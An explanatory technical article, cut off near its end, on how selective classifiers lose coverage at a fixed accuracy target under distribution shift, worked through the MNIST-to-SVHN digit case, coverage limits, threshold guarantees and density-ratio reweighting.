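# Why classifiers lose coverage at a fixed accuracy target under distribution shift, and what abstention then costs

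## How a classifier abstains, and what coverage measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, for example a picture of a digit to one of the ten digits. An ordinary classifier answers every time, but a selective classifier has an extra rule for declining some inputs. It usually leaves those to a person, in the hope of making fewer mistakes on the rest. Researchers also call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, and the idea goes back to the 1950s.

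A classifier that can abstain is judged by its accuracy on the inputs it answers and by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers. If accuracy has to stay fixed, coverage can fall sharply when the data change. In one experiment, a digit classifier with 99.40% accuracy on handwritten digits could answer only 0.08% of house-number photographs while keeping 90% accuracy on those it answered.

### Coverage at a fixed accuracy target

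For an input x, a classifier f computes a probability for each class, and its answer f(x) is the class with the highest probability. A second function, g, assigns each input a numerical confidence score. The selective classifier outputs f(x) if g(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold, and abstains otherwise. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition and assumes that every input on which the model abstains goes to a person, a step known as deferral.

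Given N inputs whose correct labels somebody knows, Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the two quantities as plain counts:

coverage(τ) = (number of inputs with g(x) ≥ τ) / N

selective accuracy(τ) = (number of inputs with g(x) ≥ τ and f(x) correct) / (number of inputs with g(x) ≥ τ)

Lowering the threshold can only raise coverage. It usually lowers selective accuracy, though not at every step. An accuracy target a, such as 90%, turns the pair into one number:

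coverage at accuracy target a = the largest coverage(τ), over all thresholds τ for which selective accuracy(τ) ≥ a

If no threshold meets the accuracy target, the coverage is zero. Chen and colleagues add one refinement: when people have labelled some of the inputs to retrain the model, those inputs drop out of both counts, so coverage becomes a share of what is left. (Conformal prediction, a neighbouring field, uses "coverage" for something else: how often a set of candidate labels contains the right one.)

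Coverage at a fixed accuracy is a suitable measure when the application sets the required accuracy. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) argues for it in map-making, where a wrong house number is worse than a missing one. The target was 98%, roughly the accuracy people achieve. The system could transcribe as many numbers as it could at that accuracy and leave the rest to human operators, and coverage would grow as systems improved.

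Suppose a classifier labels ten images and gets seven right. The table lists the images from highest to lowest confidence score. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that row's score, so that the classifier answers only for that image and those above it.

| Confidence score | Answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 1/1 = 100% |
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 2/2 = 100% |
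| 0.96 | right | 30% | 3/3 = 100% |
| 0.93 | wrong | 40% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 4/5 = 80% |
| 0.84 | right | 60% | 5/6 = 83% |
| 0.77 | right | 70% | 6/7 = 86% |
| 0.69 | wrong | 80% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 7/9 = 78% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 7/10 = 70% |

The lowest threshold that meets a 90% accuracy target is 0.96, which gives 30% coverage. The classifier gets the fourth image wrong, and its later correct answers never raise selective accuracy above 86%. For an 80% target, the lowest threshold is 0.77, which gives 70% coverage. Selective accuracy falls to 75% and then recovers as the threshold drops to 0.77, so the definition searches all thresholds instead of stopping at the first one that misses the target.

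Swapping the scores of the first and fourth images gives a wrong answer the highest score. The classifier's ten answers don't change, and seven are still right. Coverage at 80% accuracy stays at 70%, but coverage at 90% accuracy drops to zero, because offsetting a mistake at the top would take nine right answers and there are only seven.

Which images the classifier answers depends on how their scores compare with the threshold, not on the size of the scores themselves. If we square every score and the threshold, the classifier still answers the same images.

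Coverage read from such a table is based on the best threshold, chosen using the correct labels. A system in use has to set its threshold beforehand, on other data, so it may do worse than the measured coverage.

### From a price on abstaining to softmax response

C. K. Chow introduced the reject option in 1957 and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). His rule is usually stated in terms of a penalty for abstaining instead of an accuracy target. In the version in Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining, where c is between 0 and 1. Let p(x) be the probability that the most likely class for x is correct. The expected penalty for answering is then 1 − p(x), while the penalty for abstaining is always c. The classifier minimizes its expected penalty by answering whenever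 the chance of error, 1 − p(x), is no greater than c. If the penalty for asking a person is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the classifier should answer when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.1 is stricter than an accuracy target of 90%, because it limits the chance of error on each answered input, while the target limits only the average. Suppose a classifier has a 99% chance of being right on half its inputs and an 82% chance on the other half. Under Chow's rule it should abstain on the second half, but under the accuracy target it may answer everything, since its average accuracy is 90.5%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats these as separate problems, called the "cost-based" and "bounded-improvement" models, alongside a third in which the user fixes the coverage.

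Chow's rule is optimal if p(x) is the true probability. In that case, inputs exactly at the threshold are wrong with probability c, so one can calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, without checking any answers. A trained network only estimates p(x), so neither result is guaranteed to hold when that estimate is used.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to deep networks without setting a penalty for abstaining. They argued that it is hard to say how bad an unnecessary handover from an autopilot to the driver is relative to a driving error. Instead, the user sets an acceptable error rate, and the method looks for the threshold that gives the most coverage within it. The method's statistical guarantee requires the labelled sample and later inputs to come from the same distribution.

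For the confidence score they mostly used softmax response. The last layer of a classifying network is usually a softmax, which converts raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, one per class; softmax response is the largest of them. Other researchers had objected to treating these numbers as probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv replied that a selective classifier needs only a sensible ranking, which is the point about squared scores above. (They write κ for the score and keep the letter g for the yes-or-no decision, a trap for anyone who reads the papers side by side.)

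Geifman and El-Yaniv's network had 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, when it answered everything. With the permitted error set at 1%, it still answered 78.56% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, a score that takes more computation because it runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. It did about as well as softmax response on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, it had more than 20% error at 60% coverage, compared with 10% for softmax response. Geifman and El-Yaniv said they knew of no rigorous explanation for why softmax response works. All these tests used held-out images from the same collections as the training images, so they are evidence only about ranking on familiar data.

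### MNIST and SVHN

The two digit collections in the 0.08% result both look easy to a person and both have ten possible answers, but they differ in nearly everything else.

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *THE MNIST DATABASE*). Its makers scaled every digit to fit a 20-by-20 box and centred it on a blank background, so a classifier doesn't have to handle clutter or odd framing. Classifiers routinely score high on it. The results listed on the same page include a convolutional network (the standard design for images) with 0.6% error as early as 2003, and two systems that each combined several such networks, with less than 0.3% error, in 2011 and 2012.

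In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), Netzer, Wang and colleagues built the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset from Google Street View images of urban areas in various countries. They used a detector to find house numbers and paid online workers to transcribe them. The dataset has 73,257 digits for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 extra ones. The extra digits are somewhat easier because the researchers raised the detector's confidence threshold to collect them, and so kept the clearer signs.

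The version of SVHN that resembles MNIST consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour crops with one digit in the middle. Parts of neighbouring digits often show at the sides, according to Stanford's download page, *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*. Running one classifier on both collections requires first converting the images to a common size and number of colour channels.

Most SVHN digits are printed, which should make them easier to recognise, but fonts, colours, lighting and blur vary enormously. In the original photographs the digits range from 9 to 403 pixels in height, with a median of 28, so some crops are enlarged from very few pixels. Netzer and colleagues tested themselves on the images and estimated human accuracy at 98.0%. Their best system, trained on SVHN itself, reached 90.6%. Its 2011 methods are now old, but the result gives some idea of how much harder SVHN is than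 MNIST, which the team already regarded as essentially solved.

MNIST and SVHN also differ in class balance. The ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, while in SVHN low digits outnumber high ones and 1 is the most common, as expected when street numbering starts at 1.

### Distribution shift

A distribution here describes how likely each combination of input and correct label is. Distribution shift means that the data a model must classify (the shifted data) comes from a different distribution than its training data (the source data). For a model trained on MNIST, for example, SVHN is shifted data.

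Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. The move from MNIST to SVHN is a fair example, because a 7 is labeled 7 whether it is handwritten on a form or photographed on a house. The mix of classes also changes between these two datasets, which the definition allows. If the same pen strokes counted as a 1 in one country and a 7 in another, that would be a different kind of shift, and even a classifier that was perfect on the source data would have to relearn its answers.

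LeCun and colleagues built MNIST from two older collections of handwritten digits, one by US Census Bureau employees and one by high-school students. The original plan was to train on the employees' digits and test on the students'. But the employees wrote much more neatly, and the test score would have depended on which group was used for training and which for testing. So LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups equally in both the training and the test set, with no writer appearing in both. An MNIST test score thus measures how well a classifier reads digits by new writers from the same two groups. Photographs of doors differ from MNIST digits much more than the two groups' handwriting differed from each other.

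Some simple arithmetic shows how little a source score guarantees. Let r(x) be the chance that the classifier is right on input x. Write P(x) for how common that input is in the source data and Q(x) for how common it is in the shifted data. Then

accuracy on source data = sum over all x of P(x) · r(x)

accuracy on shifted data = sum over all x of Q(x) · r(x)

Under covariate shift, r(x) is the same in both lines because neither the classifier nor the correct labels have changed, so only the weights differ. But house-number photographs have a weight of practically zero in MNIST, so r(x) could take any value from 0 to 1 on them without changing the MNIST score. Two classifiers that agree on all handwritten digits could both score 99.40% on MNIST, even if one also reads house numbers and the other answers "1" to any photograph. Predicting anything about SVHN from that score therefore requires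 a separate reason to think that what the classifier learned from handwriting also applies to photographs.

The same holds for the confidence score and the threshold. Suppose the classifier in the ten-image example is run on new data with its threshold still at 0.96. We can't tell from the old table how many new images will score above 0.96, or how many of those it will classify correctly. Chen and colleagues point to two possible problems: selective accuracy may fall below the accuracy target, or coverage may be so low that people end up doing most of the work. Low coverage can be detected by counting abstentions, but detecting a drop in selective accuracy requires labeling some of the shifted data.

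## Why coverage collapses between MNIST and SVHN

The 0.08% result comes from Chen and colleagues, who designed a way to adapt classifiers to shifted data and also measured how a classifier does without it. Their digit classifier is a small convolutional network, with four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They enlarged the MNIST images to 32 by 32 pixels, converted them to colour to match SVHN's format, and scaled all pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. Then they trained the network with 20 passes through the MNIST training set, without showing it a single house number. (They give MNIST's size as 5,500 training and 1,000 test images, about a tenth of the real collection, so these are probably counts per class.)

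The network got 99.40% of MNIST's test images right but only 24.68% of the 26,032 images in SVHN's test set. Random guessing would get 10%, and always answering "1" would get about 20%, because about one in five SVHN test digits is a 1. The network did about five points better than always answering "1", which suggests that a little of what it learned from handwriting carries over to photographs.

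With softmax response as the confidence score, coverage at 90% accuracy was 0.08%, or about 21 images. Chen and colleagues also built an ensemble by training five copies of the network for another 1,000 steps on MNIST, each with a different random seed, and averaging their class probabilities. The ensemble had 26.87% accuracy on SVHN and 0.12% coverage. The difference from 0.08% is smaller than the variation in the ensemble's coverage between runs, which was about 0.1 points.

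The softmax-response results were identical across three runs, presumably because all three used the same trained network. Another network with the same design and MNIST score might do somewhat better or worse on SVHN.

### The coverage limit

Low accuracy alone limits coverage, however good the confidence score is. Suppose a classifier has accuracy A on N inputs and has to meet an accuracy target a. It has A · N right answers in total. If it answers k inputs, at least a · k of those answers must be right, so a · k can't exceed A · N. Dividing both sides by a · N gives

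coverage = k / N ≤ A / a

The coverage limit is therefore A / a, or 100% if A is at least a. A perfect confidence score reaches this limit because it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. As the threshold drops, the classifier first gives all its right answers and can then give wrong ones until its accuracy falls to the target.

For SVHN the limit is 24.68% / 0.90 = 27.42%, the same maximum that Chen and colleagues give for this classifier. At that limit, it would answer 2,742 of every 10,000 images, 2,468 correctly and 274 incorrectly.

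The ten-image example from the previous section works the same way on a small scale. The classifier got seven images right. In a perfect order those seven would come first, and an eighth answer would bring selective accuracy down to 7/8, or 88%, so coverage at 90% accuracy would be 70%. The actual order gave 30%. (The formula gives 78%, but a classifier can't answer a fraction of an image. With 26,032 images the rounding is negligible.)

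The limit splits the lost coverage on SVHN into two exact parts:

- lost to wrong answers: 100% − 27.42% = 72.58 points
- ordering loss: 27.42% − 0.08% = 27.34 points

The network misclassified 75.32% of the images. The figure in the first line is slightly lower, at 72.58 points, because a 90% target allows some wrong answers. Softmax response reached only 0.3% of the coverage limit, so the ordering loss is almost as large as it could be.

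These two numbers don't measure how much coverage each kind of improvement could recover. A perfect confidence score would add only 27.34 points. Higher accuracy could recover both parts, because a classifier with 90% accuracy on all of SVHN could answer every image, even with a useless confidence score. Below 90% accuracy, coverage depends on both accuracy and how well the confidence score orders the images. For example, answering half the images at 90% accuracy requires an overall accuracy of at least 45%, and 45% is enough only if the ordering is perfect.

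### Why three answers in four are wrong

Netzer and colleagues estimate that people read 98.0% of SVHN digits correctly. Unreadable photographs can therefore explain only about two of the 75 percentage points of error, and the rest comes from what the network learned.

Training reinforces whatever separates the ten digits in the training images. In MNIST, the strokes always have high pixel values, the background is near zero, and the digit sits alone in the middle. A network can therefore learn that high values along a vertical line in the centre mean a 1, which works very well on MNIST. In an SVHN photo of a house number, the same pattern could come from a pale door frame, a neighbouring digit or the wall beside a dark numeral. When a dark digit is on a light plate, the strokes have lower pixel values than the background, the reverse of every training image.

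Colour causes a less obvious problem. The usual way to convert a grey image to RGB is to copy each grey value into the red, green and blue channels. If Chen and colleagues did this, the three channels were identical in every training image, and training changed the network's first-layer weights for all three by the same amounts. Any differences between those weights come from their random starting values. These differences don't affect the network's answers for grey images, but they do affect its answers for a red numeral on a green door.

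The network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals using averages recorded during training. MNIST images are mostly empty background, unlike the photographs in SVHN, so averages recorded on MNIST are likely to be wrong for SVHN. Rabanser and Papernot list recomputing the averages on the new data as one remedy for distribution shift.

All of these explanations fit what we know about the two collections and the network, but Chen and colleagues didn't test them separately. Changing one property at a time, for example by giving MNIST digits coloured backgrounds or adding neighbouring digits, would show how much each contributes.

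### Why the right answers don't come first

A network that misclassifies most photographs could still reach 27.42% coverage if it were less confident about the ones it misclassifies. A mathematical result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) helps explain why we shouldn't expect that lower confidence.

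The result concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw outputs are linear functions of the input (plus a constant). Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Past some point, αx stays in a single region for good. From there on, the raw output for class k is

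f_k(αx) = α · s_k + b_k

where s_k and b_k are fixed numbers for that direction. The class with the largest s_k pulls ahead of the others at a steady rate, and the softmax converts a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose two classes have equal b and their values of s differ by 0.5. At α = 2 the lead is 1 and the softmax response is 73%. At α = 10 the lead is 5 and the response is 99.3%, and at α = 20 it is 99.995%. The response rises only because the input has moved further from the training data, whether or not the leading class is correct.

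Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, under a condition on the network's weights that they consider very weak. They add that a reject option won't detect such inputs.

However, the theorem doesn't prove anything about SVHN, because it requires inputs that can grow without bound, and pixel values in Chen and colleagues' experiment stay between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues write that it doesn't directly apply to images. It still helps explain what softmax response measures. A high value means that an input lies well to one side of the boundaries the network has drawn between digits, not that it resembles a training digit. A photograph with strong edges in places that count heavily towards a 7 can get a high score, whatever digit it shows.

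Some other designs do become less confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on how close an input is to the training examples. Far from all of them, each class gets about the same probability, or about 10% for ten digits. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class to an ordinary network also prevents confidence in the original classes from becoming arbitrarily high far from the data.

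But lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs doesn't by itself raise coverage, because coverage depends only on the order of the scores. To recover any of the 27.34 points, the score must separate the photographs the network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies, not just mark them all as unfamiliar.

The 0.08% coverage means that more than 10% of the answers are wrong in every larger group of top-ranked images, but it doesn't show how bad the ordering is below the top. If the classifier were right on 89% of the 5,000 highest-scoring images, coverage at 90% accuracy could still be 0.08%, yet lowering the target by one point would raise it to at least 19%. At the other extreme, the order below the first few dozen images could be no better than random. Coverage at other accuracy targets would help to tell these cases apart, but Chen and colleagues don't report it for unadapted SVHN.

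The score contains some information, at least for the highest-scoring images. Only a quarter of all the answers are right, so if the order were random, the chance of 90% right answers among the first 20 or so images would be less than one in a hundred million.

### The limit on other shifts

Chen and colleagues ran the same test on seven other shifts:

- **CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10:** The ten classes of small photographs stay the same, but CINIC-10 adds shrunken images from ImageNet.
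- **FMoW:** The network sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. It trains on images from 2002–2013 and has to classify images from 2016–2018.
- **Amazon Review:** The classifier predicts a star rating from the text of a review, and the shifted data comes from different reviewers.
- **DomainNet:** A network trained on photographs of 345 kinds of object has to recognise them in clip art, paintings or sketches (three separate shifts).
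- **Otto:** The data is a table of products in nine categories. Chen and colleagues used an outlier detector to pick out the most unusual fifth of the products as shifted data.

Their accuracies give the coverage limit for each shift, which we can compare with the coverage softmax response achieved before adaptation. The last three columns are for the shifted data.

| Shift | Accuracy target | Accuracy, source data | Accuracy, shifted data | Coverage limit | Actual coverage | Ordering loss (points) |
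|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | 90% | 99.40% | 24.68% | 27.42% | 0.08% | 27.34 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 90% | 90.46% | 71.05% | 78.94% | 57.43% | 21.51 |
| FMoW | 70% | 46.25% | 38.01% | 54.30% | 32.39% | 21.91 |
| Amazon Review | 80% | 65.39% | 61.40% | 76.75% | 26.79% | 49.96 |
| DomainNet, photographs to clip art | 80% | 63.45% | 33.37% | 41.71% | 21.50% | 20.21 |
| DomainNet, photographs to paintings | 70% | 63.45% | 26.29% | 37.56% | 18.16% | 19.40 |
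| DomainNet, photographs to sketches | 70% | 63.45% | 16.00% | 22.86% | 7.16% | 15.70 |
| Otto | 80% | 80.72% | 66.09% | 82.61% | 62.90% | 19.71 |

Chen and colleagues set lower accuracy targets for harder datasets, so the coverage figures aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison is the fraction of the limit that each classifier reached, which is 0.3% on SVHN and ranges from 31% for sketches to 76% for Otto on the other shifts. The sketch classifier is less accurate on its shifted data than the digit classifier is on SVHN, yet it can answer 7.16% of the images, probably in part because its 70% target is easier. The near-total collapse on SVHN is extreme, but ordering loss lowers coverage by at least 15 points on every shift in the table.

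For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Otto, accuracy on the source data is above the target, so the classifier could answer every source input. All the coverage it lacks on the shifted data was therefore lost in the shift. A moderate drop in accuracy can cause a much larger drop in coverage. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 19 points and coverage by 43, with about half of the coverage loss due to wrong answers and half to ordering. On Otto, accuracy fell by 15 points and coverage by 37.

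Amazon Review has the largest ordering loss, but the shift may not be the main cause. Accuracy fell by only four points between the two groups of reviewers, and the coverage limit would be 82% even on the source data. A four-star review can read much like a five-star one, so the classifier may also separate its mistakes from its correct predictions poorly on reviewers from the source data. Checking this would require the actual coverage on the source data, which Chen and colleagues don't report.

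### The gap between the real and ideal curves

The coverage limit assumes one accuracy target. Rabanser and Papernot make a similar comparison at every level of coverage. For a classifier with overall accuracy A, they define an ideal curve that gives the best possible selective accuracy at coverage c:

- ideal selective accuracy = 1, if c ≤ A
- ideal selective accuracy = A / c, if c > A

They call the difference between ideal and actual selective accuracy the selective classification gap. In the ten-image example, the ideal at 40% coverage is 100% and the actual is 75%, so the gap is 25 percentage points.

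Setting the ideal curve, A / c, equal to the accuracy target a and solving for c gives the coverage limit, A / a. On a graph of selective accuracy against coverage, the gap is the vertical distance between the ideal and actual curves, and ordering loss is the horizontal distance between them at the accuracy target. For SVHN at 24.68% coverage, the ideal selective accuracy is 100% and the actual one is below 90%, so the gap is more than 10 percentage points.

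Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of terms for different causes. The one that matters most here is the ranking term. As before, let r(x) be the chance that the classifier is right on input x. Then

ranking term at coverage c = average r(x) over the share c of inputs with the highest r(x) − average r(x) over the share c with the highest confidence scores

If every input has one certain label, r(x) is always 0 or 1, and the first average equals the ideal selective accuracy. The ranking term then equals the whole gap. This should be close to true for SVHN, since people can read nearly all of its digits.

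The approximation term in the sum should measure how far the classifier is from the best possible one on the inputs it answers, but the printed formula doesn't. With two classes, 0 and 1, it averages the absolute difference between r(x) and the probability that the label is 1. If an input certainly belongs to class 0, that probability is 0. A correct answer of 0 then makes r(x) equal 1 and contributes the largest possible error, while a wrong answer of 1 makes r(x) equal 0 and contributes none.

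This also breaks the bound. Suppose every input has a 30% chance of belonging to class 1 and the classifier always answers 1. It is right 30% of the time whichever inputs it answers, so at 30% coverage the gap is 100% − 30% = 70 points. The printed terms total only 30 points, all from the term for unavoidable label noise. The bound holds if the approximation term instead measures how much more accurate the best possible classifier would be on the answered inputs. Here that adds 40 points, bringing the total to 70. The split of SVHN's lost coverage into wrong answers and ordering loss doesn't depend on this term, because it is calculated only from the coverage, the accuracy and the target.

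Rabanser and Papernot also tested how the gap changes under distribution shift, using three kinds of data:

- **Two moons:** This is an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, one per class. They slanted the test points, rotated them by 30 degrees or moved them sideways and down.
- **CIFAR-10C:** This consists of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity.
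- **Camelyon17:** The classifier looks for cancer in medical images, and the test images come from a different hospital than the training images.

They found that stronger shifts moved the actual curve further below the ideal one, and concluded that abstaining no longer picked out the easy inputs. They drew each ideal curve from the classifier's accuracy on the shifted data, so the ideal curve already reflects the drop in accuracy, and the widening gap is an additional loss.

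That fits the SVHN result, but a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the confidence score has become worse at ranking. If a score ranks inputs at random, its selective accuracy equals the classifier's overall accuracy, A, at every coverage, and its average gap over all coverages is −A · ln A. That average is 5 points for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 25 points for one with 70% accuracy, even though the ranking is equally uninformative in both cases. Lower accuracy could therefore explain some of the growth that Rabanser and Papernot observed.

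The two-moons test also differs from the digit case in that moving the points puts one crescent where the other used to be, so the correct label changes at some positions. This isn't pure covariate shift, though CIFAR-10C and Camelyon17 are closer to it.

### Fixed accuracy or a fixed threshold

The 0.08% result assumes that someone adjusts the threshold until selective accuracy on SVHN reaches 90%. A deployed system might instead keep a threshold chosen on the source data, in which case it fails differently.

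Suppose the developers choose the threshold on MNIST, using the same rule of maximum coverage at 90% accuracy. The network is 99.40% accurate on MNIST, so it meets the target without abstaining, and the rule could set the threshold to zero. The system would then answer every SVHN image and get 24.68% right, 65 points below its target, with no abstentions that might warn the developers. The same rule would give 71.05% accuracy on CINIC-10, where the target is 90%, and 66.09% on Otto, where the target is 80%.

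Careful developers might choose a stricter threshold, such as one that gives 99.9% accuracy on MNIST. Chen and colleagues didn't test thresholds fixed on source data, so we don't know how many SVHN images such a system would answer. But their coverage figure shows that no threshold gives both 90% accuracy and more than 0.08% coverage on SVHN, which is about one image in 1,250. The stricter threshold would therefore either miss the accuracy target or leave almost every image to people.

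The 0.08% coverage is a best case, because it uses the best threshold, chosen with the correct labels. Labelling a random sample of 1,000 photographs wouldn't be enough to find that threshold, because on average fewer than one of them would score above it. Rabanser and Papernot estimate that choosing a threshold from a sample of m inputs shifts coverage by an amount on the order of √(c(1 − c)/m), where c is the coverage. For c = 0.08% and m = 1,000, that is about 0.09 percentage points, which is more than the coverage itself.

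## The case for keeping the classifier and letting it abstain

People who would keep the digit classifier as it is can argue that its 0.08% coverage on SVHN shows abstention working. The network misreads three house numbers in four, and the abstention rule sends nearly all house numbers to a person who can read them. A review takes a little time, while a wrong answer may do far more damage. Rabanser gives the example of a wrong diagnosis that leads to a life-threatening medical decision, and Geifman and El-Yaniv want human experts to handle the cases a medical classifier declines.

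Abstaining becomes easier to justify as a shift makes the classifier worse. Suppose the human reviewer is always right. The network makes 7,532 mistakes if it answers all 10,000 house numbers, so sending them all to the reviewer is cheaper if a mistake costs more than 1.33 times as much as a review. On MNIST, where the network makes 60 mistakes in 10,000, a mistake would have to cost more than 167 times as much as a review. Reviewers who make mistakes of their own weaken the case somewhat.

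Keeping the classifier also avoids retraining. A hospital that bought its model from a supplier may be unable to retrain it, but it can still set a threshold. A threshold can also come with a bound on the error rate, regardless of the network or confidence score used.

The argument depends on that bound because abstention is only safe if the threshold is right. A threshold chosen on MNIST for 90% accuracy could let the network classify every house number without abstaining.

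### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a permitted error rate r* (10% for a 90% accuracy target) and a number δ, the chance the user accepts that the guarantee will turn out false. The confidence level is 1 − δ. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Collect m labelled examples that played no part in training. This is the calibration sample. Sort it by confidence score.
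2. Try a threshold in the middle of the list. Count the n examples that score at or above it, and the e examples among them that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true error rate at that threshold.
4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise raise it. Go back to step 2, halving the remaining range each time.

The search takes k steps, where k is log₂ m rounded up. The bound b is the solution of

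sum over j from 0 to e of C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ / k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The left side is the probability of making e or fewer mistakes in n answers if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were above b, a count as low as e would be a stroke of luck with a probability below δ/k. Dividing δ by the number of steps keeps the total chance of being fooled at any step below δ.

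Take 1,000 calibration images, a permitted error rate of 10% and δ = 5%. The search has ten steps, so each gets 0.5%. The first four might go like this:

| Images answered | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 6.8% | lower the threshold |
| 750 | 66 | 8.8% | 11.8% | raise it |
| 625 | 42 | 6.7% | 9.7% | lower it |
| 687 | 53 | 7.7% | 10.7% | raise it |

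The remaining six steps search between 625 and 687 answers, so final coverage is between 62.5% and 68.7%. At 750 answers the observed error was below 10%, but not by enough to rule out luck. The guarantee therefore lowers coverage by at least six points here, and a larger calibration sample would reduce the loss.

The procedure returns the last threshold it tried and that threshold's bound, which users should check because it can be far above r* when the score ranks examples badly. The proof also has a small gap. It assumes the thresholds were fixed before anyone saw the labels, but the search picks each threshold based on the mistakes at the previous one. Fixing a list of thresholds in advance and dividing δ by its length closes the gap. With a list of 50, the bound in the third row rises from 9.7% to 10.4%, and the user has to accept slightly lower coverage.

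The error bounds that Geifman and El-Yaniv published are tighter than the ones their formula gives. For CIFAR-10 with 1% permitted error, their classifier answered 3,911 of 5,000 calibration images and got 31 wrong. With their δ of 0.1%, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, but they report 0.99%. Their best-known result is a guarantee of 2% error on ImageNet with 99.9% confidence and almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the correct class is among the model's top five. The formula gives about 2.3%. In all 38 of their tests, the error on held-out images stayed below the published bound, so the thresholds worked well in practice. But anyone who needs 99.9% confidence will get less coverage than they report.

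### Where the proof needs the same distribution

The formula treats each answered calibration example as a coin toss that comes up "wrong" with a fixed probability, which is the error rate on the distribution the calibration examples came from. If later inputs come from a different distribution, their error rate is different, and the formula gives no information about it.

The digit classifier made 60 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test images, so the procedure can guarantee an error rate below about 0.8% at 95% confidence, even if the classifier never abstains. That guarantee is valid for new digits like MNIST's, but on SVHN the same threshold gives an error rate of 75.32%.

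Calibrating on labelled house numbers would make the proof valid again, but even with SVHN's whole labelled test set as the calibration sample, the procedure couldn't guarantee 90% accuracy at any threshold. At the best threshold for 90% accuracy, the classifier answers only about 21 of the test images. Even if all 21 answers were right, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 13% at 95% confidence, and it takes 29 answers without a mistake to get the bound below 10%. Every larger group of top-ranked images has an observed error above 10%.

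### Reweighting the source examples

Under covariate shift there is a way to use labelled source examples to estimate the error rate on shifted data. As before, let P(x) and Q(x) be how common input x is in the source data and the shifted data, and r(x) the chance that the classifier is right on it. Let S(x) be 1 if the classifier answers x and 0 if it abstains. Then

error rate on answered shifted data = sum of Q(x) · S(x) · (1 − r(x)) / sum of Q(x) · S(x)

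The density ratio w(x) = Q(x) / P(x) measures how many times as common x is in the shifted data as in the source data. Replacing Q(x) with P(x) · w(x) turns both sums into weighted averages over the source data, where labels are available. This works because r(x) is the same in both datasets.

Suppose 90% of the source photographs are sharp and 10% are blurred, while the shifted data is 50% sharp and 50% blurred. Each sharp source photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each blurred one gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Out of 1,000 labelled source photographs, the classifier gets 18 of the 900 sharp ones and 20 of the 100 blurred ones wrong, for a source error of 3.8%. The weighted errors total 18 × 0.56 + 20 × 5 = 110 out of a weighted total of 1,000, so the estimated error on the shifted data is 11%. A threshold that easily met a 90% accuracy target on the source data would miss it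 after the shift.

The weights make the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on 100 blurred photographs. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which is 360 here. If only one source photograph in 1,000 were blurred, that photograph would have a weight of 500, and the effective sample size of the 1,000 examples would be about four.

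In practice nobody knows w(x) exactly, but *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) describes several ways to estimate it. One is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from shifted ones, which needs no class labels. If that classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives x a probability h(x) of being shifted, then w(x) = h(x) / (1 − h(x)). This formula produces extreme weights when the second classifier can easily tell the two kinds of input apart.

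They prefer kernel mean matching, which chooses weights to match the averages of many features between the two datasets and caps each weight. When the datasets overlap little, they also leave out shifted inputs that have no good counterpart in the source data. Their work is about conformal prediction sets, but the weights serve the same purpose here. The guarantee is exact only with the true weights, and with estimated weights it depends on how good the estimates are.

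### Certify or refuse

In *Certify or Refuse* (August 2026), Liu, Qiao and colleagues build a full procedure on this idea. The user sets a permitted error rate α and a coverage floor β, the smallest share of shifted inputs that the classifier must answer. The procedure then either returns a threshold that meets both requirements with confidence 1 − δ or returns none. They added the floor because, without it, a classifier could easily meet the error requirement by abstaining on almost everything.

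The version meant for practical use makes these assumptions:

- The shift is a covariate shift, and the density ratio never exceeds some known number B.
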